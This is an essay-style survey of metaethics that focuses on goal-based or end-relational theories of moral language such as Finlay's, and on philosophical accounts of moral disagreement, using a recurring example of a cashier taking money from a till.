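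Soon afterwards, in *Moral Beliefs*, Foot applied the argument to morality. If a man says that clasping one's hands three times in an hour is a good action, nobody can make sense of this until he supplies a background, perhaps that the gesture comforts a sick friend. Foot concluded that moral virtues must have some connection with human good and harm, and that people cannot call just anything good or harm. An injury to the hands, for example, harms almost anyone, because people need their hands for almost everything they want to do.

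This is a good objection to Stevenson's definition of a reason, under which even the threat of expulsion from a club could count as a reason against socialised medicine. However, Foot's argument limits what people can intelligibly condemn but does not settle what they must condemn. Ruth and Omar can agree that the taking helped the cashier and harmed the owner, and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

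### Morality and etiquette

Foot had also claimed in *Moral Beliefs* that everyone has a reason to be just, but she gave this up in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant called an imperative hypothetical if it depends on what a person wants. For example, "You should take the early train" is hypothetical if it depends on the listener wanting to be in London by nine. A categorical imperative applies whatever the person wants, and Kant thought that moral imperatives were categorical.

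Foot agreed that people use the moral "should" in this way. If the listener turns out not to be going to London, the speaker will withdraw the advice about the train. Ruth will not withdraw "You shouldn't take money from the till" just because the cashier shows that honesty serves none of the cashier's desires. But Foot pointed out that "should" works the same way in etiquette. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person covers even those who think it silly, yet nobody infers that they have a reason to obey it. So the fact that a moral "should" applies to people who don't care about morality does not show that they have a reason to obey it either. A thief who cares nothing for honesty may be wicked, but Foot thought people act irrationally only when they defeat their own purposes.

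Some readers feared that this made morality depend too heavily on people's inclinations. Foot replied that the citizens of Leningrad were not discouraged during the German siege by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the enemy. People can likewise fight for justice because they care about it.

Foot's argument separates whether a moral claim is true of someone from whether that person has a reason to act on it, a distinction that later goal theorists rely on. She eventually abandoned the 1972 view. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that virtues are good in human beings as deep roots are good in an oak, because of how each species lives.

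### Mackie's definition of "good"

J. L. Mackie gave a definition of "good" that a goal theorist could accept, although he thought moral claims were false. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he proposed that "good" means roughly "such as to satisfy requirements (etc.) of the kind in question". The context shows which requirements apply. A good knife satisfies the requirements of people who want to cut things, and a good sheepdog satisfies the standards judges use at sheepdog trials. Once the standards are clear, it is a matter of fact whether a dog meets them.

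Mackie thought "good" had this general meaning in moral sentences too, but that people who use such sentences have a special kind of requirement in mind. They think the situation itself requires something of people, whatever anyone wants or has agreed to. Mackie argued that no such requirements exist. Moral codes vary between societies, and he thought people's different ways of life explained this more easily than differing success in perceiving the same requirements. The requirements would also be very strange, because merely knowing about one would have to direct a person to act. So if Ruth means that the taking violated such a requirement, her claim is false.

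Stephen Finlay agrees that nothing has this absolute authority but denies that this makes moral claims false. In a summary on his USC Dornsife research page, he argues that even if people assume that morality has such authority, the assumption does not affect the meaning or truth of what they say. He compares moral judgements to judgements about motion. People once thought that things moved or stayed still absolutely, whereas physicists now hold that a thing moves only relative to something else. Nobody concludes that everyone who said "The cart is moving" spoke falsely. People can therefore make true claims while misunderstanding what kind of claims they are. The comparison holds for morality only if moral words would still be useful without the assumption, as "moving" is. Mackie thought that the claim to authority was too central to remove.

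### Water and H2O

Goal theorists who identify goodness or rightness with a natural property have to answer Moore's open question argument. In the 1970s, work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam on names and on words like "water" gave naturalists a new reply.

In 1700, someone who fully understood the word "water" could not have known that water was H2O. Even if they had known the word "H2O", the question "Is this water H2O?" would have stayed open however long they reflected. Yet water is H2O, so two expressions can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing. Moore inferred from the open question that "good" and "what we desire to desire" differ in meaning, and then that goodness is a different property from being what we desire to desire. The water example shows that the second inference is invalid. Matthew Chrisman, in a review of Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues*, describes a camp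 of naturalists who accept that moral words express distinct concepts but hope to reduce moral properties to natural ones empirically.

The reply removes an obstacle but gives no evidence that rightness is a fact about ends. Chemists could discover what water is because people already used the word for the stuff that falls as rain and fills lakes, and chemists could analyse samples of it. A naturalist has to say what corresponds to these samples in ethics. An emotivist will answer that nothing does, and that the question stays open because "good" expresses an attitude. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment raises the further worry that speakers in another community might use "good" for a different property and yet seem to disagree with us.

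### Railton on rightness

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) proposes a natural property and tries to show that it helps explain things, as H2O does. Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and wants milk to settle his stomach. But he is unknowingly dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and circumstances. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids. This makes clear fluids good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie now thinks.

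Facts like this can explain behaviour. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may come to want them on later journeys without learning why they helped. Railton thinks people's desires tend to move towards their real interests through this kind of trial and error.

Railton explains moral rightness by widening the point of view from one person to everyone. Roughly, an act or arrangement is right if people would rationally approve of it when they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everybody affected equally. He also argues that a society that disregards a group's interests tends to produce discontent in that group, which can lead to unrest and then to pressure for different rules. He admits that other forces often overcome this pressure. It also does little for those who cannot protest, such as animals and very young children, whose interests count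 as much as anyone's under his definition.

Unlike Perry's account, Railton's yields a verdict when either the cashier or the owner has to lose, because Railton weighs the cashier's need for electricity against the owner's loss. He therefore needs a way to compare how much different people's interests matter, which Perry had thought impossible without arbitrary weights.

Railton can leave open why everyone's interests should count *equally*, because he does not claim that his account is what every speaker means by "right". He thinks it fits what people call right well enough, and explains enough, to be worth adopting, even if it slightly revises ordinary usage. He also agrees with Foot that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. Mackie would say that this leaves out the authority people claim when they make moral judgements.

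Railton chose one property for all moral speakers. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser suggested that different people use moral words for different things. If Ruth explains what she means by "wrong", investigation can settle whether the taking was wrong in her sense. Muehlhauser recognised that many people cannot say what they mean, and regarded helping them find out as a separate and harder task.

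### "Ought" as a word for probability

Finlay also thinks that what people mean varies, but he traces the variation to a single meaning. *Oughts and Ends* (Finlay 2021, first published in 2009) starts with non-moral sentences. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means roughly that, given the evidence, rain is more likely than the alternatives. Most philosophers treat this "ought" as a different word from the one in "You ought to keep your promises". Finlay points out that "must" and "may" also have both kinds of use. "You must have a job" can be a guess about someone's income, but adding "in order to earn money" turns it into a requirement. He suggests that the added phrase accounts for the whole difference, and that the same is true of "ought".

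In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay extends the account to "good" and "reason". Something is good relative to an end if it makes that end more likely. A reason for doing something is an explanation of why doing it would be good. An "end" can be any possible outcome, whether or not anyone wants it.

The practical upshot for "ought" is simple.

- "S ought to do A" means that an implicit end is more likely if S does A than if S does anything else open to S.

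In his official definition, Finlay instead asks which action is most likely *given that* the end comes about, because he wants "ought" to mean the same as in the sentence about rain. The two versions agree if we treat each action as equally likely beforehand. He justifies this assumption by the purpose of advice, since an adviser speaks as if the other person's decision were still completely open.

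The definition also avoids a puzzle about hypothetical imperatives. "If Max is trying to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd" sounds true. So if Max is trying to evade arrest, it seems to follow that he ought to mingle with the crowd, even if he has committed a serious crime and ought to surrender. Finlay rewrites the sentence as "In order that Max evades arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd". Here we suppose that Max escapes and compare the ways he might have done it. The rewritten sentence doesn't depend on Max's desire to escape, so nothing follows from that desire about what he ought to do in any other sense.

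### The cashier's options

Suppose the cashier can take the forty pounds, ask the owner for an advance, or wait until payday. The table gives invented probabilities for two ends.

| Option | Chance that the electricity stays on | Chance that the staff go on trusting one another with the till |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money | 90% | 20% |
| Ask for an advance | 50% | 95% |
| Wait until payday | 10% | 85% |

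If the end is keeping the electricity on, the cashier ought to take the money. If the end is preserving trust, the cashier ought to ask for an advance, and taking the money is the worst of the three options. Both claims are true, and they don't contradict each other because they are about different ends.

The official definition gives the same results. Suppose each option is equally likely beforehand. If we then learn that the electricity stayed on, the chances are 60% (90 out of 150) that the cashier took the money, 33% for asking and 7% for waiting. If we learn instead that trust survived, the chances are 10% for taking, 47.5% for asking and 42.5% for waiting.

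The account needs the assumption that the cashier is equally likely to choose each option. Suppose instead that the cashier is timid, with a 1% chance of taking the money, a 9% chance of asking and a 90% chance of waiting. If the electricity then stays on, the cashier most probably waited and was lucky (62.5%). Without the assumption, the account would imply that the cashier "ought" to wait in order to keep the electricity on, although waiting is the least effective way to do it.

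People often have both ends in mind. If the two outcomes are independent once the cashier has chosen, the chance of achieving both is 18% for taking, 47.5% for asking and 8.5% for waiting, so the cashier ought to ask. But this calculation leaves out how much each end matters. If the electricity powers a child's breathing machine, most people would change their verdict, though the probabilities in the table stay the same.

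Finlay can account for importance by choosing a more complicated end, such as achieving the greatest expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. In *Weight for Stephen Finlay* (2013), Daan Evers finds it hard to combine the theory with an account of how much reasons weigh, so that "She ought to do it" would entail that the balance of reasons favours doing it. He tries an account based on expected utility and a simpler one, but neither produces the entailment. He thinks goal theorists may have to accept its absence. His Oxford thesis, *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, raises further problems about judgements that involve several ends, but still ranks Finlay's theory above the other theories that do without objective moral facts.

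In a simpler apparent counterexample, the surest way for Max to evade arrest might be to shoot himself, but nobody would say that he ought to do so in order to evade arrest. Finlay answers that the speaker's end is really for Max to escape *unharmed*, or that the speaker has left suicide off the list of relevant options. Both answers are reasonable, but they let the theorist adjust the end or the options whenever a verdict looks wrong, until it looks right. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence about the speaker's end that does not come from the verdict itself.

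Finlay thinks his definition survives Moore's test when the end is explicit. Apart from cases where other ends interfere, he cannot imagine an action that is more likely than any alternative to achieve some end but is not what one ought to do to achieve it. If the end is left out, the question can stay open just because nobody has said which end is meant.

### How a remark about means becomes a demand

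So far the theory covers advice to fugitives, but moral claims seem different in two ways. Speakers make them without mentioning any end, and they press them on people who don't care about the ends a philosopher might suggest. In one of Finlay's examples, a speaker tells Grover that he ought to brush his teeth more often. If Grover says that he doesn't care about his health, the speaker does not withdraw the claim. But a speaker who advises Max to mingle with the crowd will drop the advice on learning that Max doesn't intend to escape.

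To explain this, Finlay draws on the British philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and clear, and from this they work out what else the speaker must have in mind.

1. Ruth tells the cashier, "You ought not to take money from the till." She does not mention an end, so the cashier has to find one in the context.
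2. Normally a speaker leaves an end out only if it is obvious. It may have come up already, or it may be the known function of a thing, as with a clock or a guide dog. Failing these, the natural assumption is that everyone in the conversation cares about the same end.
3. Ruth therefore speaks as if the cashier shared her concern for trust among the staff.
4. They both know that the cashier doesn't. Ruth is not confused about this, so she must have some other purpose in speaking as if it were so.
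5. The cashier understands that she is demanding that it *be* so.

People do this in other situations. A parent usually announces "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" just after someone has belched. The mother in Stevenson's example did the same when she told her children "We all like to be neat". Finlay thinks such remarks show what people can *do* with a sentence whose meaning is purely descriptive.

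The cashier need not know exactly which end Ruth has in mind. In a community with a shared morality, listeners can often guess, because they know what people there expect of one another. At other times a speaker may mean only that the action serves some important ends, as Finlay suggests a parent might when saying "You ought to eat your veggies!" The child learns that the parent is demanding this and that, in the parent's view, something important depends on it.

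Finlay concedes that people don't usually think they are talking about ends when they use "ought", and that this is a serious objection to this explanation. He answers that what people mean by their words differs from what they think they mean. This is possible, since speakers follow many rules of grammar that they could not state. But he admits that he has shown only that people *could* use "ought" in this way, not that they do.

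### Disapproval without emotive meaning

The link between moral judgement and motivation has a similar explanation. Gregory (2015), in a review of *Confusion of Tongues*, describes a man kicking a photocopier that will not scan. A bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." The sentence describes how the machine works, but the bystander is also recommending that the man log in. According to Finlay, moral sentences recommend and condemn in the same indirect way. If Ruth says that the cashier ought not to take the money and leaves the end unstated, her listeners will naturally assume that she cares about that end. They learn that she opposes taking the money, although that isn't what her words mean.

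Finlay and the emotivists therefore agree about most of what Ruth is doing. She shows disapproval, tries to change the cashier's attitude, and may fail to move someone who accepts all her facts. Ayer and Stevenson treat her disapproval as part of the moral word's meaning, while Finlay thinks listeners infer it from her decision to use a descriptive sentence in that situation. In abstracts on the USC Dornsife page, he calls this a *conversational* implicature. He distinguishes it from a conventional one, which a word carries by a rule of the language, as "but" suggests a contrast.

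People can cancel what they convey conversationally, so Ruth can say "If the staff are to trust one another, the cashier ought not to take the money, but I don't care whether they do" without contradicting herself. Finlay notes that someone can judge that a murderer who wants to escape detection ought to use poison, and still not approve of poisoning. He also thinks his theory allows for amoralists such as Nadia, who agrees with Ruth about what morality requires but is unmoved. Her judgement has moral content, but she does not take a moral stance herself.

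The embedding problem is also much less serious. Disapproval is not part of the meaning of "ought", so the word means the same after "if", where Ruth conveys no disapproval.

Gregory raises a more serious difficulty, which is that Grice's principles are about conversation, but people also make moral judgements silently. If a woman changes her mind about how she ought to live, we expect her behaviour to change even if she tells nobody. An account of what listeners infer cannot explain that. According to Gregory, Finlay replies that thoughts can be indirect in something like the way speech is (people can think sarcastically), and that several of the supposed problems don't arise for thought at all. Gregory doubts that these replies are enough.

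Finlay's account of deliberation offers a better answer. He holds that people deliberate because they want something, and that the end behind a private "ought" is whichever one is motivating the deliberation. If the woman is asking what she ought to do to have few regrets, and finds that she ought to leave her job, she already has the desire that will move her to leave. This explains why new beliefs about means affect behaviour, but it does not explain a change of mind about ends, which on Finlay's theory is a change in what she wants rather than a discovery about what she ought to want.

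### Whose end counts

In Finlay's account, the context of a conversation determines whose end counts, and the end may be one that nobody present has. This lets him explain why people distinguish what they morally ought to do from what they legally or prudently ought to do. He says the word "ought" is the same in each case but the ends differ. For example, "One ought not to talk with one's mouth full" is about avoiding offence, and "You ought to believe what you have good evidence for" is about having true beliefs.

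Finlay's theory also makes some appalling claims true. In a review of *Confusion of Tongues* for The Philosophers' Magazine, the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford gives the example of Saddam Hussein telling his military planners in the 1980s, "We ought to use our chemical weapons on the Kurds." If chemical weapons were the most effective means to his end, Saddam may have spoken truly, according to the theory. Blackford does not think this refutes it, because he expects every theory of moral language to conflict with some common conviction.

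A goal theorist can make this result easier to accept. People who reject Saddam's statement are usually thinking of the victims, and relative to the end of protecting them, he ought not to have used the weapons. Calling the statement true when he says it doesn't endorse it, just as agreeing that poison is a good means of murder doesn't endorse murder. But most people who reject what he said believe that *he* said something false, and on this theory they are mistaken. The Philosophers' Magazine concludes that Finlay avoids Mackie's view that moral claims are false, but only by attributing another large error to ordinary speakers, who think that their moral claims are true absolutely.

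The review also points out that Finlay does not analyse "right" and "wrong", as he acknowledges in a footnote. His theory therefore does not cover Ruth's "Taking that money was wrong". Reading it as "The cashier ought not to have taken the money", relative to moral ends, would be too weak, because people ought to do many generous things that it would not be wrong to leave undone. "Must not" is closer, since on Finlay's account it means that the end cannot come about if the person does the act. But this is probably too strong, because the staff might still trust one another despite the theft.

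Specifying the moral ends raises a further problem. Chrisman illustrates the theory with "Max ought to turn himself in", and takes the end to be that Max does what is morally right. On that reading, the claim can be true even if Max has no wish to do right. But the end is described as "morally right", so the analysis explains one moral word with another. To avoid this, Finlay has to describe moral ends in non-moral terms, as he does when he suggests that people condemn torture in order that innocent people not suffer.

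Laskowski argues in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat* that even if the meaning of moral words is relative to ends, naturalism does not follow without further assumptions about how the context supplies the end. Non-naturalists can resist those assumptions. They could accept everything Finlay says about "ought" and add that, in moral talk, the end is that people do what has the irreducible property of being right.

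### Speaking to someone who lacks the end

Ruth can truly say that the cashier ought not to have taken the money even if the cashier doesn't care about trust, because the cashier's desires don't affect whether taking it made trust less likely. Finlay agrees with Foot that this leaves open whether the cashier has any reason to care. In an abstract on the USC Dornsife page, he argues that reasons unconnected to a person's motives do exist, but don't *matter* to that person.

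If the cashier does not share Ruth's end, Ruth can still put pressure on the cashier by talking as if they shared it. A cashier who has read Finlay can say, "I see that you want me to care about trust, but I don't." Stevenson's theory leaves Ruth in much the same position with a listener who accepts every fact and keeps a different attitude. MacIntyre's complaint about emotivism, that moral words get their prestige from seeming to appeal to an impersonal standard, therefore applies here too. Finlay can reply that Ruth has also stated a fact that the cashier can check, though the cashier may already have known it.

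### Ends for their own sake

Explanations by ends have to stop somewhere. Ruth may say that people ought not to steal because stealing destroys trust, that they ought to preserve trust because it prevents suffering, and that they ought to prevent suffering, without giving a further reason. Finlay takes the last claim to mean that people ought to prevent suffering in order to prevent suffering. This is trivially true, but people assert trivial truths for a purpose, as when they say "It ain't over till it's over." Ruth's purpose here is to demand that others care about preventing suffering.

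Chrisman objects that this account makes too many "ought" claims true. It implies that "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" is true, because Max is certain to count blades of grass if we assume that he does, but most people would call the claim false. The account also blurs the difference between "ought" and "must", since the probability is 1 in either case. And people feel there is a real question about whether Max ought to live morally or for his own wellbeing when these conflict, which is hard to explain if both answers are trivially true.

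Chrisman suggests how Finlay might respond. When we call the claim about grass false, we may be rejecting the preference a speaker would convey by asserting it. The question may feel open because we wrongly think such claims state something absolute. Gregory singles out for praise a small piece of linguistic evidence for Finlay's view. If "good for its own sake" means "good for promoting itself", then nothing can be bad for its own sake, since nothing makes itself less likely. English speakers do say "good for its own sake" but apparently never say "bad for its own sake". Non-naturalists would not expect this, because they think suffering is bad in itself just as happiness is good in itself. They could answer that we use "for the sake of" with things people pursue.

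Chrisman draws another objection from Aristotle. Helping people in need is part of living morally, not a cause that later produces it. Each may also make the other likely to a similar degree, since people who live morally tend to help and people who help tend to live morally. Yet we say that Max ought to help in order to live morally, and not the reverse. Comparing probabilities doesn't seem to capture this difference in direction.

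### Do ends need justifying?

Omar may accept everything in the table about the cashier and still ask why trust should be the end that counts. He could ask the same about any other end a goal theorist named, such as the staff's happiness. This is perhaps the most natural objection to any goal-based account. Facts about what serves an end seem to matter morally only if the end is worth pursuing, and whether it is worth pursuing looks like a moral question that the account was supposed to answer.

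Perry and Railton answer by defining morality in terms of an end, which for Perry is harmony among interests and for Railton is equal concern for everyone's interests. One can then ask why morality in that sense is important. Foot thought in 1972 that it was enough to say it matters to those who care about it.

Finlay holds that every "ought" is relative to some end. He thinks that when people weigh one end against another, they usually judge both by a further end. For example, Max may compare his freedom with his moral obligations by asking which choice he will regret least. This need not lead to an endless search for a supreme end, because people also choose between the ends they care about most by seeing how each fits with things they care about less.

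Finlay tests his theory on the mythical king Cepheus, who must sacrifice either his kingdom, Joppa, or his daughter, Andromeda. Suppose Cepheus cares about nothing else. He seems able to ask which he ought to save, although he has no further end that could give the question a sense. Finlay accepts that on his theory there is nothing for Cepheus to find out. But Cepheus still has to decide what he *will* do, and people can deliberate about that without looking for a fact about what they ought to do, since otherwise nobody could choose between two equally good options.

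But Cepheus would naturally use the word "ought", and Finlay allows that this use may be purely expressive, just as an atheist may say "Thank God for that!" to express relief. This is a large concession to the emotivists, who always said that moral language does something other than state facts when people have no further end to appeal to. It also brings back the embedding problem. If Cepheus reasons "If I ought to save Joppa, I ought to send for the guards," and his "ought" expresses only a decision, Finlay needs to explain what the word means after "if", just as Blackburn and Gibbard do.

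A 2020 symposium on *Confusion of Tongues* in the journal *Analysis*, with comments by Alex Worsnip, Janice Dowell and Glen Koehn, covered the choice of ends among other subjects. Worsnip had already argued, in *'Ought'-Contextualism Beyond the Parochial*, that the bare claim that the meaning of "ought" varies with context is not very controversial; the controversy is over what varies. He favours an "ecumenical" view, on which people sometimes use "ought" relative to their own or their community's standards, and sometimes relative to whatever standards are objectively correct, if there are any. On this view, Omar can sensibly ask why trust should count even when he has no further end in mind, because he is asking about the correct standards.

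According to the USC Dornsife page, Finlay's reply considered whether the relativity should be ecumenical in this way or "go all the way down". His own theory requires the latter. If even one use of "ought" referred to objectively correct standards, he would have to explain what makes a standard correct, and his reduction of moral facts to facts about probability would be incomplete. Worsnip's view has the advantage of taking Omar's question at face value, but it implies that if there are no objectively correct standards, Mackie was right about every claim that presupposes them.

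Dowell objected to Finlay's method of presenting his definitions as analyses of what moral words mean. She argued that they cannot be correct as analyses, and that he would do better to defend them as something else. This would bring him closer to the naturalists who compare goodness with water. Finlay also replied to this criticism. Giving up the claim about meaning would weaken his case, because his best evidence is linguistic: the single "ought" in predictions, advice and moral criticism, and the way disapproval comes and goes with the context.

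Finlay (2023), in *Beyond Normativity*, tries to explain why philosophers find it so hard to stop asking the question about ends. He separates the descriptive content of a moral judgement from the motivated perspective of the person who makes it. He thinks that non-cognitivists, subjectivists and objectivists all treat the two as one, and differ over whether they favour the perspective of the person judging, the person judged or the theorist. On this view, when Omar asks whether trust is really worth pursuing, he is looking in the content of Ruth's judgement for something that belongs to her perspective. A non-naturalist will reply that Omar may share her perspective completely and still wonder whether they are both right to have it.

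## Whether each side can explain moral disagreement, from 1990 on

Moore thought that people who disagree about right and wrong contradict each other, Ayer denied that they ever really dispute about values, and Stevenson located the conflict in their attitudes. None of them had a precise account of what a disagreement is. Since about 1990 philosophers on both sides have tried to supply one. A theory of moral language should explain why Ruth and Omar disagree about the cashier while two people who like different flavours of ice cream do not.

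### Cases that an account has to get right

This debate is mostly about disagreement as a state that two people can be in without ever speaking to each other, rather than as a quarrel. *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (Bernard 2025), a Leeds master's thesis, takes an example from John MacFarlane in which the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians disagreed about whether to burn or bury the dead, even before travellers told either people about the other. So an account of disagreement cannot require the parties to know of each other, let alone to want to change each other's minds.

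People can also disagree when they have no aim in common. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, imagines that someone has poisoned Frank's dog and Frank is taking revenge by cutting down a tree so that it falls on his neighbour's house. Dora tells him he ought to stop, but he insists he ought to carry on. She wants to protect the neighbour's property and he wants revenge, but they plainly disagree.

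Not every difference is a disagreement, however. In *Disagreement without belief*, Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021) give the example of Amelia, who prefers vanilla ice cream, and Brooke, who prefers chocolate. Neither has any reason to change her preference. Two chess players each want to win, and only one of them can, but it would be strange to say that they disagree, because there is nothing they disagree about.

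Núñez gives a harder case, also from chess, in *Expressivism, Moral Psychology and Direction of Fit*. Jack is playing Sally and wants very much to beat her. He thinks that chess players ought to make whatever move gives them the best chance of winning, and he sees that Sally would win if she castled. So he judges that she ought to castle, though he doesn't want her to. Judy, who is watching, thinks that people ought to let their opponents win, so she judges that Sally ought not to castle. Jack and Judy disagree, but Jack's judgement can't simply be a favourable attitude towards Sally's castling, because he has no such attitude.

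### Attitudes that cannot both be satisfied

On the simplest emotivist account, two people disagree if their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. This counts the chess players as disagreeing, along with two burglars who are separately after the same diamond. Stevenson avoided that result by adding that at least one party must have a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude, and a chess player has no motive to talk her opponent out of wanting to win.

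With this addition, the account excludes too many cases, including that of the Greeks and the Indians. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley point out that someone can disagree with a dying relative about the afterlife without wanting to change the relative's mind. They also give an example from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*. King Ar-Pharazôn believes that attacking Valinor would be good for his people. Sauron disagrees, because he knows that it would destroy them, but he wants them destroyed and so has no motive for correcting the king.

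Michael Ridge raised a more general problem in 2013. If conflicting attitudes are enough for disagreement, two people with incompatible fantasies should disagree, but they don't. Someone who thinks that only conflicting beliefs amount to disagreement can reply that beliefs aim at truth and fantasies do not. Emotivists need some other way to tell which attitudes count. In 2009, James Dreier had similarly challenged expressivists to explain why clashing attitudes amount to disagreement at all. They can't just point out that Ruth is against the taking and Omar is not, because Brooke and Amelia also differ over vanilla without disagreeing.

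Simon Blackburn explains moral disagreement by the need to live together. If a husband wants to allow smoking in the family's house and his wife wants to forbid it, they disagree, because the house can have only one policy. Núñez contrasts them with two people who have different rules for their separate houses and do not disagree. Blackburn thinks moral discussion is like the couple's discussion. This account fits Ruth and Omar, who work in the same shop, but as Bernard notes, it is hard to say what the Greeks and the Indians had to settle together.

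### Plans for another person's situation

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard proposed that to judge what someone ought to do is to plan what to do in that person's exact situation. In one of his examples, set on the Ides of March, Brutus wants Caesar to go to the Senate, where the conspirators are waiting. Brutus can still think that Caesar ought to stay at home for his own good. On Gibbard's account, Brutus then plans to stay at home if he is ever in Caesar's position. Caesar plans to go, so they disagree in plan even though both want Caesar to go.

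This also explains how Jack can plan to castle if he is ever in Sally's position while hoping that she overlooks the move. But it is less clear that Jack and Judy still disagree. Suppose Jack *believes* that he would castle in Sally's position, and Judy *believes* that she herself would not. These beliefs are about different people and can both be true. Núñez argues that their plans don't conflict either, since Jack is planning for himself and Judy for herself. Gibbard tried to give the plans a common subject by having Jack and Judy each plan for the case of *being Sally*. Núñez replies that the corresponding beliefs about what each would do as Sally still don't conflict.

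Núñez turns this into a dilemma for anyone who thinks a moral judgement is an attitude that moves a person to bring something about. If Jack's and Judy's attitudes are both about what Sally does, they can disagree, but Jack must want her to castle. If each attitude is about what the person who holds it would do, Jack need not want her to castle, but he and Judy no longer disagree.

Gibbard argues in defence that people benefit from planning together. Caesar would have benefited from considering Brutus's plan, which he could not have adopted without giving up his own. Ridge objected that this makes disagreement depend on whether discussion is useful. As Bernard explains the objection, there may be no point in considering an amoralist's plans, yet amoralists may be the people we disagree with most.

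Ridge's own account appeals to hypothetical advice instead of actual discussion. Two people disagree about what a third should do if they would give that person incompatible advice when speaking honestly, candidly and without hypocrisy. Two pieces of advice are incompatible, in his sense, if nobody could follow both without being irrational. The Greeks and the Indians would have given incompatible advice about funerals, and Jack, if he were honest, would tell Sally to castle. Ridge can also explain why fantasies don't count, since a person who expresses a fantasy is not advising anybody to share it.

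This account handles the cases well, but Bernard reports a worry that advising without hypocrisy just means recommending what one would do oneself, in which case Ridge is still relying on Gibbard's plans. The account also seems to get the order of explanation wrong. Jack and Judy would give Sally different advice *because* they disagree about what she should do, so their advice seems to be evidence of their disagreement rather than what it consists in.

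### A reason to change one's mind

Perhaps no description of people's attitudes is enough to explain moral disagreement. In *A normative theory of disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017) argue that calling something a disagreement is itself a judgement about reasons, and they set three conditions for disagreement.

1. Two people have different attitudes.
2. They share a project that has standards for forming and keeping attitudes.
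3. Given those standards, the difference between their attitudes implies that at least one of them has a reason to change.

Suppose Andy plans to paint a fence red all over and Bianca plans to paint it green. If they are painting it together, one of them has a reason to give way, so they disagree. If they are competing to cover more of the fence in their own colour, neither has a reason to give way, so they don't disagree, though their plans still conflict. The same account applies to beliefs. Two strangers with opposite beliefs about whether vaccines cause autism share the project of believing what is true, so whichever is wrong has a reason to change their belief.

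Shemmer and Bex-Priestley tested whether people apply the word "disagree" to attitudes other than beliefs. They gave 200 people a story about two friends, Buba and Kiki, who have decided to spend the evening together. Both think a film and a restaurant would be equally good, but their community despises indecision, so each picks one arbitrarily. Buba will go only to a film and Kiki only to a restaurant. The researchers excluded participants who had misunderstood the story, for example by assuming that the friends had changed their views about which option was better. Of the rest, 80% thought Buba and Kiki disagreed.

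The result supports Stevenson against anyone who thinks that all disagreement is between beliefs, though the story is about an evening out rather than right and wrong. A variation counts against another expressivist account, Alex Worsnip's 2019 proposal that two people disagree if their attitudes would be incoherent in a single mind. In this version, Buba and Kiki are happy to spend the evening apart, and each arbitrarily forms a plan for what to do in either person's position. One mind could not coherently hold both plans, but Shemmer and Bex-Priestley think the friends no longer disagree, since neither has any reason to change.

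The normative account is harder to apply to morality, because it requires a shared project. Ruth and Omar may share the project of running the shop on terms that everyone can accept. An abolitionist and a slave-owner do not obviously share any project, though few people disagree more deeply. Bernard notes that Bex-Priestley and Shemmer leave open which projects people share and where the standards come from. They also leave open whether the question of who shares a project is a normative one. If it is, an abolitionist can insist that the slave-owner belongs to a common project whether he likes it or not. But then someone who rejects that judgement can deny that the abolitionist and the slave-owner disagree, which seems wrong.

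Bernard tries to avoid relying on a contingent project. The thesis builds on Neil Sinclair's suggestion that two mental states disagree if they cannot both fulfil their functions, and on Alisabeth Ayars's view that to judge what someone ought to do is to make a decision on that person's behalf. The function of a decision is to produce an intention. Bernard proposes that moral judgements disagree if they cannot jointly bring about the relevant states of mind in the person they concern. The function of Jack's judgement is to make Sally intend to castle, and the function of Judy's is to make her intend not to, but Sally cannot coherently intend both.

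This gives Jack and Judy a common subject without implying that Jack wants to lose, but it requires an unusual idea of a decision. Núñez argues against Ayars that a decision on someone else's behalf often seems to have no effect on the mind of the person who makes it. It is also hard to see how a judgement that Caesar should have stayed at home could have the function of producing an intention in Caesar, who died two thousand years ago.

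### Moral Twin Earth

Goal theorists seem to start with an advantage because they think moral judgements are beliefs, and everyone agrees that beliefs can conflict. Their difficulty is showing that people who seem to disagree have beliefs about the same thing.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons illustrated this difficulty with a thought experiment aimed at naturalists who held that "good" stands for whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, as H2O regulates the use of "water". Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call XYZ "water". A visitor from Earth who learned this would conclude that the word means something different there, and nobody would say that the two planets disagree about what water is.

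People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They evaluate actions with these words, generally avoid what they call wrong, and treat such questions as especially important. But suppose our use of "wrong" tracks a property related to the consequences of actions, while theirs tracks one related to duties. If the naturalists are correct, "wrong" stands for different properties on the two planets, and a visitor from Earth who argues with the inhabitants about promises is talking past them. Horgan and Timmons thought it much more natural to say that they disagree about what is wrong.

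The problem also arises for views that don't say a property regulates the use of a word. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, applies a similar case to the naturalist view that "wrong" stands for whatever people would apply it to after considering all the relevant information. With full information, Susan might apply it to acts that fail to maximise happiness, and Fred to acts that break Kant's categorical imperative. Their opposed verdicts about a lie could then both be true. Ruth's and Omar's opposed verdicts about the cashier could also both be true if they judge by different ends.

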